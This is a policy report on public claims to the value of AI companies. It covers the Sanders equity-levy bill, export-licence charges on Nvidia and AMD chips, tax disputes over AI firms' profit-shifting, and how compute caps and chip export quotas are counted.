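Ninety days is very little time to decide which patents, servers and engineers belong to each business, and the company would make the first division. Its shareholders would own all of the non-AI business but only half of the AI business, so every $1 billion of value assigned to the non-AI business instead of the AI business would make them $500 million better off. The two businesses could also keep trading with each other, so the non-AI business could, for example, keep a valuable dataset and charge the AI business a high price to use it.

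The bill's rule on moving abroad is stronger. Current law treats a foreign company that takes over an American one as American for tax purposes if the old shareholders own at least 80 per cent of the result. For AI companies, the bill would lower this threshold to more than 50 per cent. The rule would also apply to a company whose managers remained mainly in the United States, if at least a quarter of its employees, pay, assets or income was there. A company that does substantial business in its new home country would be exempt.

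This would stop a company from escaping the tax by relocating, but it would not stop founders from incorporating their next company abroad. As written, the tax would still apply to that company, because it covers "any corporation or partnership" and does not mention nationality. But an American statute is unlikely to make a Taiwanese chip maker issue shares that a court in Taiwan would recognise.

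### The penalties for not paying

If a company pays too little, its tax is recalculated under the bill at 60 per cent instead of 50. The difference between the new figure and what the company has already handed over "shall be added to the tax". The bill does not make clear whether this difference includes the unpaid tax or is added to it. The table shows the result for a company that has 100 million shares and owes another 100 million.

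| New shares handed over on time | Treasury's final holding if the penalty includes the unpaid tax | Treasury's final holding if the penalty comes on top |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 million of 250 million (60%) | 250 million of 350 million (71.4%) |
| 80 million | 150 million of 250 million (60%) | 170 million of 270 million (63.0%) |
| 99 million | 150 million of 250 million (60%) | 151 million of 251 million (60.2%) |

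The words "added to the tax" favour the harsher reading, but the choice of 60 per cent suggests that the drafters wanted the Treasury to end up with 60 per cent. The harsher reading also makes more sense as a deterrent. Under the milder one, a company that withholds a million shares ends up in the same position as one that withholds all of them, so a company that has decided to withhold some has no reason to hand over the rest.

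The penalty is not severe on either reading. If the company is worth $100 billion, complying costs its owners $50 billion. If officials catch it after it has paid nothing, the owners lose $60 billion on the milder reading and about $71 billion on the harsher one. By the deterrence condition, D > p(D + F), evasion pays unless the chance of detection is above 83 per cent on the milder reading or 70 per cent on the harsher one.

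A large company cannot easily hide its share count, so officials would almost certainly notice an outright refusal. But the government could easily have less than a 70 per cent chance of proving a case against a company that reports AI receipts just below $200 million or keeps valuable assets on the non-AI side. The bill also leaves in place the existing tax-law defence against this kind of penalty for a taxpayer that had reasonable cause and acted in good faith.

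The bill replaces the ordinary penalty for filing no return with a flat $1 million. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, reads this as an addition to the shares the company owes. Even so, $1 million is 0.002 per cent of a $50 billion tax, while the ordinary penalty can reach 25 per cent, or $12.5 billion.

The flat $1 million penalty may also create a loophole. The bill classes its 60 per cent rule as an accuracy penalty, and under existing law accuracy penalties apply only when a taxpayer has filed a return. A company that filed nothing might therefore escape the 60 per cent rule and face only the flat penalty. Officials could still claim the shares and prosecute managers for wilful evasion, but the fine itself would be negligible. Applying the 60 per cent rule to companies that do not file would close the loophole.

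### The commission that would vote the shares

A seven-member commission inside the Treasury would vote the shares and place representatives on each company's board. The president would appoint the members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, with no more than four from one party, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members could not own shares in the companies, or work for any of them for five years after leaving the commission. The commission would publish its votes every quarter.

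The board seats could help with enforcement as well as control. Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out that owners have direct access to information and can act before harm occurs, while regulators tend to react afterwards. A director appointed by the commission could see a questionable contract with the non-AI business before the company signed it.

With half of the votes, the Treasury could block a resolution but could not pass one if every private shareholder voted against it. It would usually win, though, because some shareholders never vote. Its directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and the bill would protect them from lawsuits for doing so. Sanders told Roll Call that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful AI developments.

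Those aims may conflict with paying the public. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, gives the fund's expected size in its title. The bill would let Congress spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, or $350 billion, which fits Sanders' estimate of about $1,000 per person. But the bill does not require the fund to sell any shares, and Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half of the companies and receive the same dividends, so the companies, many of them still unprofitable, would have to pay out $700 billion a year.

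### The constitutional objections

The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill's constitutionality. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect two arguments against any tax of this kind.

One argument is that the transfer is a taking of private property, for which the Constitution requires fair compensation. If the courts agreed, the Treasury would have to pay $50 billion for $50 billion of shares, so the transfer would no longer redistribute any wealth.

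The other is that the levy is a "direct tax", which the federal government must divide among the states by population. A state with a tenth of the country's people would have to bear a tenth of the tax even if it had no AI companies, which is unworkable. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from this rule, which is an advantage of collecting money instead of shares.

The bill calls its levy an excise tax on AI activity, and excises do not have to follow the population rule. That label helps, but the payment depends on how many shares a company has, not on how much AI business it does, so opponents would call it a tax on property. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say it is far from certain which taxes the population rule covers, and a company facing the loss of half its equity would have a strong reason to challenge the levy in court.

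A disagreement about ownership underlies the legal dispute. Leddy reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the funds in Norway and Alaska hold revenue from resources the government already owned or controlled. Shares of AI companies, by contrast, belong to private investors. The findings in the U.S. Senate bill, however, describe AI as a public resource because its value comes from humanity's books, code, research and conversations. That is an argument for sharing AI wealth, but a court would still have to decide whether the bill's method is lawful.

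### Charging Nvidia and AMD for permission to export

The closest thing to a sharing rule in operation has been a charge for permission to sell chips to China. *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025) reported the first version in August 2025. Nvidia and its rival AMD needed export licences, so the government did not have to prove anything about their profits.

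The arrangement had no clear legal basis, though. At the end of that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15 per cent but had not published a regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025). The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for handling a licence application. It is unclear whether either company paid anything under the arrangement.

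In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to China in return for a 25 per cent share for the government, according to HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*. Most H200 chips are made in Taiwan. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, explain that the licence terms required Nvidia to send the chips to a laboratory in the United States for testing before they went on to China, and that the 25 per cent tariff fell due when the chips entered the United States. This route let the government collect its share as an import duty, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Stocktwits' *Nvidia’s China Shipments Hit New Hurdle*.

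Trump imposed the tariff in January 2026 under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which covers imports that threaten national security. The tariff gave the payment a firmer basis than an expectation, and customs officers can enforce it by holding goods until the importer pays.

The constitutional objection is still serious. TechSpot reports that the duty applies to chips that companies resell or re-export abroad, and exempts those for American data centres. A charge only on goods that leave the country closely resembles a tax on exports. The government can reply that the chips do enter the United States and that the statute gives the president wide discretion. Nvidia and AMD are best placed to challenge the duty in court, but they wanted the sales to go ahead.

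Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If the tariff had applied to all of them at their sale price, the government would have received $600 million. The amount it collected is uncertain and could be lower, because customs officers charge duty on an import's declared value, which may be less than the final customer pays.

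The income has since stopped. On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200 chips were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Payments for a permit can therefore end without anyone breaking a rule, if the company loses interest or another government intervenes.

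Charging for permission also gives the government a financial reason to grant it. Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that Matt Pottinger, who advised Trump on Asia in his first term, told Congress that the administration was on the "wrong track" in allowing the sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, by contrast, had presented the 15 per cent arrangement as a model for other companies that sell sensitive technology to China. Any AI licence that brought in revenue would create the same conflict, because the government would lose revenue when officials refused an unsafe applicant.

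### The government as a shareholder

Mint reports that the US government has spent around $30 billion on the stakes it has negotiated so far, and that its 9.9 per cent stake in Intel is by far the largest of its 14 deals in the chip industry. It paid for the Intel shares mainly with grants it had already promised the company. The stake is valued at $41 billion, which gives the public a paper gain of about $32 billion without any dispute over Intel's profits. But the public made this gain only because Intel wanted the government's money, which a highly profitable AI company may not need.

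The US government received a "golden share" in US Steel, with special governance rights, as a condition for approving the company's takeover by Japan's Nippon Steel, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). If the law allowed it, an authority could similarly demand ordinary shares, which have lasting value, in return for approving an AI company's merger. This would not apply to companies that never need merger approval.

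Some AI companies may hand over shares without any such pressure. Prospect reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed giving 5 per cent of his company to a US sovereign wealth fund and suggested that Anthropic, Meta and Google do the same. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that Trump has called public stakes a "partnership". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours putting the shares in a sovereign wealth fund, while Bessent would use them to fund Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. By July the White House had published no details.

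A 5 per cent stake is much smaller than the stake the Sanders bill would require. A company with 100 million shares would issue about 5.3 million new ones instead of 100 million. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the public's stake would be worth $50 billion instead of $500 billion. Without a rule on later share issues, the public's holding would fall to 2.5 per cent if the company then doubled its total number of shares by selling new ones to investors.

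The argument for the smaller stake is that the public could get it soon. A company that offers its shares has no reason to hide assets or claim that the government took its property. The transfer would also be a single, visible event, and a signed agreement could make it binding.

Critics reply that the company may get more lenient treatment from the government in return. Prospect's article argues that a government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would want those companies to succeed and would be reluctant to regulate them aggressively, so Altman may see a 5 per cent stake as a low price for protection from strict regulation. It cites Norway, which has made progress on environmental sustainability but still issues licences for oil and gas projects in the Arctic. DeHaven adds that the federal government, which buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies, cannot stay neutral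 if it also owns part of them.

Public ownership would also weaken the effect of fines. If the Treasury owned half of a company, private shareholders would bear only $500 million of a $1 billion fine, and the regulator would have to double the fine to have the same effect on them. If the Treasury owned 5 per cent, private shareholders would still bear $950 million.

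## Measuring the profit and tracing what has been moved

Before officials can collect a fifth of a company's AI profit, they have to establish how large that profit is and which country it belongs to. Much of the profit comes from model weights, the billions of numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model responds. Weights, data and software are intangible assets, so a company can sell the rights to them to a foreign subsidiary by signing a contract, without moving its engineers, data centres or customers.

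### Why AI profit is hard to pin down

Developers rarely sell the weights of a leading model outright, so officials have few market prices to compare. The prices for using models are public, but they change quickly. According to the OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of active text models rose from 22 in January 2024 to 453 in April 2026, while prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80 per cent. A developer that offers the best quality for the price keeps that lead for only a few months.

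Many AI companies also sell other things. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) put its AI business's revenue at more than $37 billion a year, but it also sells AI as part of its office software. When one contract covers several products, the company divides the revenue among them based on their relative value, which it sometimes estimates from costs plus a profit margin. According to its annual accounts, Microsoft (2026) generally divides shared spending on AI infrastructure and training among its businesses based on gross margin (revenue minus direct costs).

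The method used to divide shared computing costs can change a company's measured AI profit several times over. Suppose a company spends $40 billion on computing for both its AI services and its other products. Before that cost, the AI services have a gross margin of $30 billion and the other products $90 billion. If the company divides the cost by gross margin, it charges a quarter to the AI services, which leaves them a profit of $20 billion. If it divides the cost by computing time and the AI services use 60 per cent, it charges them $24 billion, which leaves $6 billion. An accountant could defend either method, but a 20 per cent levy on AI profit would raise $4 billion under the first and $1.2 billion under the second.

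Suppliers, investors and customers are often the same companies, which makes prices harder to trust. Microsoft, for example, owns part of OpenAI and sells it computing power. Microsoft (2026) reported that its net income rose 31 per cent in the quarter to June 2026, or 22 per cent without the effect of its OpenAI investments.

A chip maker might sell an AI company $10 billion of chips and buy $10 billion of its shares. The two could instead agree on $13 billion for the same chips and $13 billion for the same shares. Each would end up with the same cash as in the first deal, but the AI company would have another $3 billion of costs to deduct from its profit over the life of the chips. The chip maker would report more income, but that would not help the public if the levy did not cover chip makers. Ordinary rules on prices within a corporate group may not apply, because neither company controls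 the other.

### How a licence fee moves profit

Transfer pricing means setting the prices that parts of one company charge each other. Governments want these to be arm's-length prices, the ones unrelated companies would agree on (Bloomberg Government, *IRS's $28.9 Billion Tax Claim Against Microsoft, Explained*, 2023). That standard is hard to apply to assets that unrelated companies seldom trade.

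Take an invented AI company with revenue of $100 billion and true costs of $60 billion. Its government charges a 20 per cent levy on profit, so the company owes $8 billion on a profit of $40 billion. It can reduce that bill in four steps:

1. It sells the rights to its model to an affiliate, a company in the same group, in a country with no levy. It sets a low price, because the sale counts as income at home.
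2. The affiliate charges the company $30 billion a year to use the model.
3. The company adds the fee to its costs, which rise to $90 billion, and reports a profit of $10 billion.
4. It pays a levy of $2 billion instead of $8 billion.

The group still earns $40 billion, but $30 billion of it now appears in the affiliate's accounts. Officials can argue that the affiliate paid too little for the rights or that it charges too much for their use. If they prove that an unrelated company would have paid $10 billion a year to use the rights, the reported profit rises to $30 billion and the levy to $6 billion. To prove this, they have to value a model that the company's staff understand far better than they do.

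A government can avoid much of this argument by basing the levy on the whole group's profit, since payments between its members then cancel out. It could claim a share of that profit equal to the country's share of the group's sales, as California and several other American states do when they tax corporations. If half of the invented group's sales were in the country, the country's share of the profit would be $20 billion and the levy $4 billion. It is easier for officials to check where customers are than to value a model. But they would need the accounts of foreign affiliates, and other countries might tax the same profit under their own rules.

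### Charging revenue, shares or compute instead

An 8 per cent levy on revenue would also raise $8 billion from the hypothetical company. The licence fee would not reduce that amount, because the fee adds to the company's costs without lowering its revenue.

The drawback of a levy on revenue is that revenue is a poor measure of ability to pay. An 8 per cent levy takes 20 per cent of the profit from a company with a 40 per cent profit margin, but 80 per cent from one with a 10 per cent margin.

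A revenue levy can also tax the same value several times. Suppose a chip maker sells $20 billion of chips to a cloud company, which sells $40 billion of computing to a developer, which sells $100 billion of AI services. An 8 per cent levy on each sale raises $12.8 billion, while a single company doing all three jobs would owe $8 billion. The levy would therefore encourage companies to merge with their suppliers, and the OECD already considers such integration a threat to competition. Governments could fix this by giving buyers credit for the levy their suppliers had paid. A foreign affiliate that had paid no levy would generate no credit, so paying it the licence fee would still not reduce the group's levy.

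Companies could still understate AI revenue by bundling AI with other products. If a $30 subscription includes office software and an AI assistant, the seller might attribute only $5 of it to AI. Revenue levies on foreign companies also provoke their home governments. Canada passed a digital services tax on large technology companies' revenue but halted it in 2025 under pressure from the United States during trade talks. Canada has since repealed the law, so Meta (2026) removed its liability for the tax from its accounts.

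A levy on compute would not depend on profit or sales. If the invented company ran four million chips all year, a charge of 23 cents per chip-hour would raise about $8 billion. The licence fee would not affect the levy, but the company could halve its bill by moving half of its chips abroad. Universities would also pay the same rate for research as companies pay for profitable services, unless the rule exempted university research.

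| Levy on the invented company | Without the licence fee | With the licence fee | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of profit | $8 billion | $2 billion | Officials must dispute the fee |
| 8% of revenue | $8 billion | $8 billion | Companies owe it even when they lose money |
| 23 cents per chip-hour | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | Companies can move chips abroad |
| Shares in the parent company | A stake in the whole group | The same stake | Owners can move assets outside the group |

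Shares in the parent resist this kind of profit shifting best. For a yearly cash payment, a sensible compromise would be a levy on profit with a minimum based on revenue. If the hypothetical company owed the greater of 20 per cent of its profit and 5 per cent of its revenue, the licence fee would cut its bill only to $5 billion, rather than to $2 billion. New companies would need some relief, because one that broke even on $100 billion of revenue would also owe $5 billion.

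### The record against Microsoft, Meta and Apple

Tax authorities have spent decades disputing how technology companies price their intangible assets. The largest cases involve companies that now also develop AI.

| Case | Tax years | Amount at stake | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Microsoft | 2004–2013 | $28.9 billion in tax, plus penalties and interest | Under appeal inside the tax authority, June 2026 |
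| United States and Facebook, first case | 2010 | Technology that the authority valued at $19.9 billion | Court valued it at $7.8 billion in 2025; final tax bill still open, March 2026 |
| United States and Meta, later case | 2017–2019 | $15.89 billion in tax, plus penalties and interest | Before the Tax Court, June 2026 |
| European Commission, Ireland and Apple | 2003–2014 | €13 billion in tax, plus interest | Final judgment for the Commission, 2024 |

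The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began auditing Microsoft in 2007, according to Outlook Business' *The IRS says Microsoft may owe about $29 billion in back taxes*. The dispute is mainly about how Microsoft divided its profit among countries and involves an arrangement in Puerto Rico. *How a slick accounting maneuver led to a $29 billion tax bill* (Kiel, 2023) calls the audit the largest in the agency's history.

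The IRS did not propose a bill until September 2023. Microsoft says it followed the rules, and argued in *An update on our IRS tax audit* (2023) that other taxes it had paid could reduce the bill by up to $10 billion. Nearly three years later, Microsoft was still contesting the proposal in the IRS's appeals office, and could go to court afterwards. The IRS was still auditing the years 2014 to 2017.

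Facebook's first case did reach a judgment. According to the U.S. Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), Facebook and its Irish subsidiary agreed in September 2010 to share the cost of developing technology. Facebook kept the rights to its existing platform in the United States and Canada, and the subsidiary received the rights for the rest of the world. The subsidiary had to pay for what Facebook had already built, and Facebook and the IRS disagreed about the price.

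The IRS sent its first notice in 2016, the trial ran from 2020 to 2022, and the court gave its opinion in May 2025. The court accepted the IRS's general method, which bases the price on the income the technology should earn. But it rejected several of the IRS's assumptions and cut the value from $19.9 billion to $7.8 billion, as Weaver's *A Tale of Two Wins* reports. Facebook's own figure was about $6.3 billion, so the court's value was only about a ninth of the way from Facebook's figure to the IRS's.

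One change was to the discount rate, which converts future income into a present value. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the court raised the rate to reflect the risks the Irish subsidiary took. Even a small change in the rate can greatly alter the valuation. If an asset will earn $1 billion next year and its income grows by 5 per cent a year for ever, it is worth $20 billion at a discount rate of 10 per cent and $10 billion at 15 per cent. An AI model's future income is even less certain than a social network's was in 2010, so experts could easily disagree by more than that.

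The initial tax bill in that case was only $1.73 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Facebook Mostly Loses on Intangibles Valuation in Tax Court*. Facebook had warned that it could owe up to $9 billion if the IRS applied its position to later years. The IRS had already lost similar cases against Amazon and the software company Veritas.

In September 2025 the IRS tried another approach, claiming $15.89 billion from Meta for 2017 to 2019, mainly through a periodic adjustment. *Meta v. IRS* describes this as revaluing the transferred property based on what it later earned. If a company sells a model to an affiliate for $5 billion and the affiliate later earns $50 billion from it, officials can use that income as evidence of the model's value instead of arguing over an old forecast.

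Meta asked the Tax Court to reject the claim, arguing that the adjustments were barred by the earlier case and broke the arm's-length standard (TaxProf Blog, *Meta Contests $16 Billion in Deficiencies in U.S. Tax Court*, 2025). The IRS replied that the earlier opinion did not stop it from considering later results (Moses, *IRS Says Meta Pricing Adjustments Not Barred By Prior Ruling*, 2026). By June, Meta was calling the claim a "do-over" (Moses, *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case*, 2026).

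A sharing rule should provide for such adjustments from the start, so that no company can say it relied on the original price. Officials should also apply them in both directions. If a model proves worthless, the company that bought the rights paid too much, and refusing to correct the price would make the rule look one-sided.

In the Apple case, the Irish tax authority had approved the arrangement. Its rulings of 1991 and 2007 allowed two Apple subsidiaries to assign most of their profit to "head offices" that, according to the European Commission, had no staff or premises. In 2016 the Commission decided that this was illegal state aid, meaning a selective advantage from a government, and ordered Ireland to recover the tax. Ireland did not want the money and appealed alongside Apple. The EU's General Court sided with them in 2020, but the Court of Justice confirmed the Commission's decision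 in a final ruling in September 2024.

Ireland had collected about €14 billion from Apple in 2018 and held it in escrow, where neither side could spend it until the courts decided. The government therefore did not have to pursue Apple for payment after the judgment. An AI sharing rule could likewise require companies to pay disputed sums into escrow, to be refunded with interest if they win. Companies would then gain much less from delay, although one with little cash might have to borrow to dispute a mistaken bill.

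The Apple case applies only partly to a national AI levy, because the Commission could overrule Ireland under EU treaties. If the United States gave an AI company a generous ruling, no outside body would have a similar power to undo it.

Some disputes end in a private settlement. EY's *Parties agree to settlement in transfer pricing case before trial date* (2026) reports that the chip company Microsemi settled with the IRS in January 2026, before trial, over tax years going back to 2007. Settling saves both sides money but produces no judgment to guide later cases.

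### Agreeing and checking prices earlier

Third-party reports can settle some facts before a dispute begins. The Sanders bill would require reports from purchasers, which can confirm a company's sales but not a licence fee paid between companies in the same group, because the same owners control both the payer and the recipient.

Public country-by-country figures help officials decide where to look. New American accounting rules led Meta to disclose in January 2026 that it had paid Ireland $567 million in income tax the year before (Bloomberg Tax, *Meta Platforms Reveals First Foreign Corporate Tax Bills*, 2026). Microsoft reports that its Irish operations centre earned 81 per cent of the company's foreign pre-tax income in the year to June 2026. That is about $50 billion, or 30 per cent of the company's worldwide pre-tax income. This concentration does not prove that any price was wrong,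 but it shows an auditor which contracts to read first.

An advance pricing agreement sets how a company will price transfers within its group, usually for several years. The company and a tax authority agree on it before the company files its returns. If two countries join the agreement, the company avoids paying tax twice on the same profit. India's 2026 budget aimed to speed up these agreements, according to *IRS Swings Back at Meta, India Delivers* (Harshberger, 2026).

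For AI, a long agreement would be risky, because a fee that looks fair one year may look unreasonable once the next model appears. An agreement could last two years and reopen automatically if revenue differed from the forecast by more than, say, 20 per cent. Ireland's tax rulings for Apple are a reason to have a second public body review each agreement, since a government may care more about keeping a company's investment than about collecting the full levy.

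### Minimum taxes and the American exception

A minimum tax limits what a company can gain from shifting profit, even if officials never prove that a price was wrong. In OECD-led negotiations in 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15 per cent for multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. The rules are known as Pillar Two.

Suppose the invented company's affiliate pays no tax on its $30 billion. Ignoring the allowance for staff and physical assets, the minimum tax is $4.5 billion. The affiliate's country can collect it first, through a domestic top-up tax. If that country does not, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

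In January 2026 the OECD published a "side-by-side" safe harbour for US-headquartered companies. It removes the Pillar Two taxes that the parent's country and other countries would charge, but keeps domestic top-up taxes. Ireland can therefore still bring the tax on an American group's Irish profit up to 15 per cent. Meta's description of the safe harbour, as exempting these companies from Pillar Two and leaving them subject only to American minimum taxes, is somewhat too broad. If an affiliate is in a country without a top-up tax, only American law can make up the shortfall. Each country that applies Pillar Two also has to put the safe harbour into its own law.

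The American corporate alternative minimum tax requires large, profitable companies to pay at least 15 per cent of the income they report to investors, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Meta Gets $8 Billion Boost From Treasury Move on R&D Book Tax*. Managers usually want to show investors a high profit, so they have less reason to understate this income. But the government can still change what counts as income for the tax. In February 2026 the Treasury changed the treatment of some research costs, and Meta recorded a tax benefit of $8.03 billion. The benefit offset part of a $15.93 billion charge from the year before, so it was not simply a windfall.

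Minimum taxes would protect an AI levy only partly. If the invented company pays 21 per cent corporate tax and a 20 per cent levy at home, it still saves $260 million on each $1 billion of profit it moves to a country that taxes it at 15 per cent. The government that collects the 15 per cent may also owe nothing to the people the levy was meant to benefit.

### Norway's norm price

Norway taxes oil companies without relying on the prices they charge their own affiliates. Under a 1975 law, the Petroleum Price Council, a public body, sets a "norm price" for various types of crude oil. The council collects sales information from the companies and hears their views, then estimates the price independent buyers and sellers would have agreed on for that oil in that period. Companies calculate their taxable income from the norm price, regardless of what they charged. They can appeal to the ministry.

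If a producer sells a million barrels to its own trading company for $60 each when the norm price is $75, it receives $60 million but is taxed as if it had received $75 million. At Norway's 78 per cent tax rate on petroleum profit, the $15 million difference adds $11.7 million to its tax. The producer gains nothing from the low price, and officials don't have to prove that it meant to avoid tax.

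The council can do this because oil is fairly standard. Independent companies trade similar cargoes all the time, and analysts can adjust for quality and transport costs. A producer also can't sell the same barrel twice or move the oilfield to another country. Norway instead uses actual sale prices for natural gas, which companies have often sold under contracts with very different terms.

A leading AI model can't be priced by comparison with similar sales, as a cargo can. Its owner can license the same weights to a thousand affiliates without using them up, and their value depends on rivals' next releases. A norm price would work better for standard computing time, which companies rent from one another. If a developer paid its own cloud affiliate $5 an hour for a chip that others rented for $3, the levy could allow a deduction of only $3. Officials would have to update the price often and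 adjust it for differences in chips, contract length and reliability.

For the weights themselves, the government could limit the licence fees a company may deduct. If the limit were 5 per cent of revenue, the invented company could deduct $5 billion of its $30 billion fee. Its profit for the levy would be $35 billion, and it would owe $7 billion instead of $2 billion. The limit would be unfair to a company whose foreign affiliate had really developed the model, so the rule could allow a larger deduction if the company produced evidence, which it already holds, of what the affiliate had spent on research staff and computing.

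## Defining shares of computing power and keeping the account

Chips are easier to count than profit, because somebody made, sold and installed each one. But a rule that limits a company's share of computing power still has to define how much each type of chip counts, which company it counts against and when the count takes place. The same chips can put a company well over its limit or within it, depending on these definitions.

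### One company, five totals

US export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. A rule can also use a reference chip as its unit. If that chip is the H100, a chip twice as capable counts as two H100-equivalents.

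Suppose a rule caps each company at 50,000 H100-equivalents. A company has 40,000 H100s and 10,000 newer chips, which the regulator rates at 2.5 each. Its total is

40,000 + (10,000 × 2.5) = 65,000,

so it is 15,000 over the cap. It could comply by giving up 15,000 H100s or 6,000 of the newer chips. The table shows how the result changes with the definition.

| How the rule counts | Counted total | Excess |
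|---|---|---|
| Rating covers processing and memory, and the whole group counts | 65,000 | 15,000 |
| Rating ignores memory, which cuts it from 2.5 to 1.8 | 58,000 | 8,000 |
| Parent has the H100s, subsidiary has the newer chips, and each counts separately | 40,000 and 25,000 | None |
| Chips count against their user, and the company rents out 15,000 H100s | 50,000 | None |
| Every chip counts as one | 50,000 | None |

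The last method is the simplest but also the worst, because the company could replace all its H100s with newer chips and have the equivalent of 125,000 H100s without exceeding the cap.

TPP leaves out memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip works, especially when it runs a finished model. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but reads its memory about 40 per cent faster. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to fit within American limits, has about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but roughly 20 per cent faster memory. Ten thousand H20s would count as 1,500 H100-equivalents by TPP, but as about 12,000 by memory speed. A regulator could rate each chip on whichever measure gives the higher figure, so that designers would gain less by lowering only one.

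Some chips may not count. The American controls cover data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their "performance density" is 5.92 or more, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. Performance density is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area. The density test makes it harder for a company to avoid the controls by using several small chips instead of one large one.

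Ratings may also need to change. If better software led the regulator to raise the newer chip's rating from 2.5 to 3, the company's total would rise to 70,000 even though it had bought no more chips. The rule should give companies time to adjust, or keep the old rating for chips they already own.

### Affiliates, tenants and time

If each affiliate is counted separately, a group can add 50,000 H100-equivalents to its limit by registering another subsidiary. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips avoids this by basing its test on the customer's ultimate parent. Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), interprets the rule's guidance as covering control as well as ownership. That would matter if a company owned only 40 per cent of an affiliate but chose most of its directors.

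Rented compute is harder to assign. Counting chips against the owner is simple because the owner has the purchase records, but this does not limit how much compute a tenant can use. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips appeared free to rent them in other countries. A cap on use should therefore count rented chips against the tenant and require the owner to identify its tenants.

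The tenant may also be working for someone else. In the table's example, the company complies by renting out 15,000 H100s, but its tenant could be a start-up that trains models for that same company. The November rule covers compute that a data centre provides "to or for" a Chinese company. According to Holland & Knight, this includes compute for a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company.

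BIS, the American export-control agency, now applies two tests to rented compute. The new rule requires a licence above 12 million TPP. BIS also says that an older control already covered chips for a data centre where a Chinese remote user takes more than half of the total compute. A Chinese company that rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s uses about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but 60 per cent of the capacity. If it rents 1,000 in a centre that has 10,000, it exceeds the threshold but uses only a tenth of the capacity.

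Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". If BIS is right, some data centres have needed a licence since 2023 but may never have recorded the percentage they needed to work that out. A new way of counting should apply only to later periods, because companies cannot retroactively collect records that nobody asked them to keep.

A cap should also be defined as applying either to each customer separately or to all customers combined. The introduction to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to compute for "companies" in one place and for "an entity" in another. If 20 unrelated Chinese customers each rented 1 million TPP, the first wording suggests counting 20 million TPP in total, while the second suggests counting each customer's 1 million separately, which would be far below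 the threshold.

The period over which a rule measures computing power also matters. Fifty thousand chips running all year provide 438 million chip-hours. If a rule limited only yearly chip-hours, a company could use the same total by running 100,000 chips for six months, and finish a large training run sooner. A rule meant to slow training should therefore limit the number of chips in use at any moment, while a rule meant to divide a year's supply fairly can limit chip-hours.

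### The country quotas that never took effect

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set quotas for most of the world. Close allies had no quota, and countries under an American arms embargo faced a presumption that BIS would refuse a licence. Every other country had a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie, and could double it through an agreement with the US government. The quota would have grown each quarter until the end of 2027 (Arnold & Porter, 2025).

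The quota took no account of population. India would have had one chip for about every 29,000 people and Luxembourg one for every 13.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was to keep the account on a public dashboard showing how much total processing performance (TPP) it had licensed for each country. The licensed amount may differ from the amount in use, because a licensed chip may never arrive and an installed one may later break or move. Many chips would also have been left out of the country quotas because, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), once a company gained trusted status, it would have its own allocation and its chips would no longer count against the host country's quota.

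Small orders also did not count towards a country's quota. Kelley Drye (2025) put the limit for these orders at 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s. Thirty recipients in one country could therefore have imported 807 million TPP in a year, which is more than the quota. The exception was reasonable for universities and small firms, but BIS would have had to check that the thirty recipients were independent of each other.

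Once a country reached its quota, BIS would have stopped approving ordinary licences. Arnold & Porter describe this as a "policy of denial" and ArentFox Schiff as a "presumption of denial", which an applicant can try to overcome. In either case the country would have broken no rule, but an exporter that shipped chips without a licence would have.

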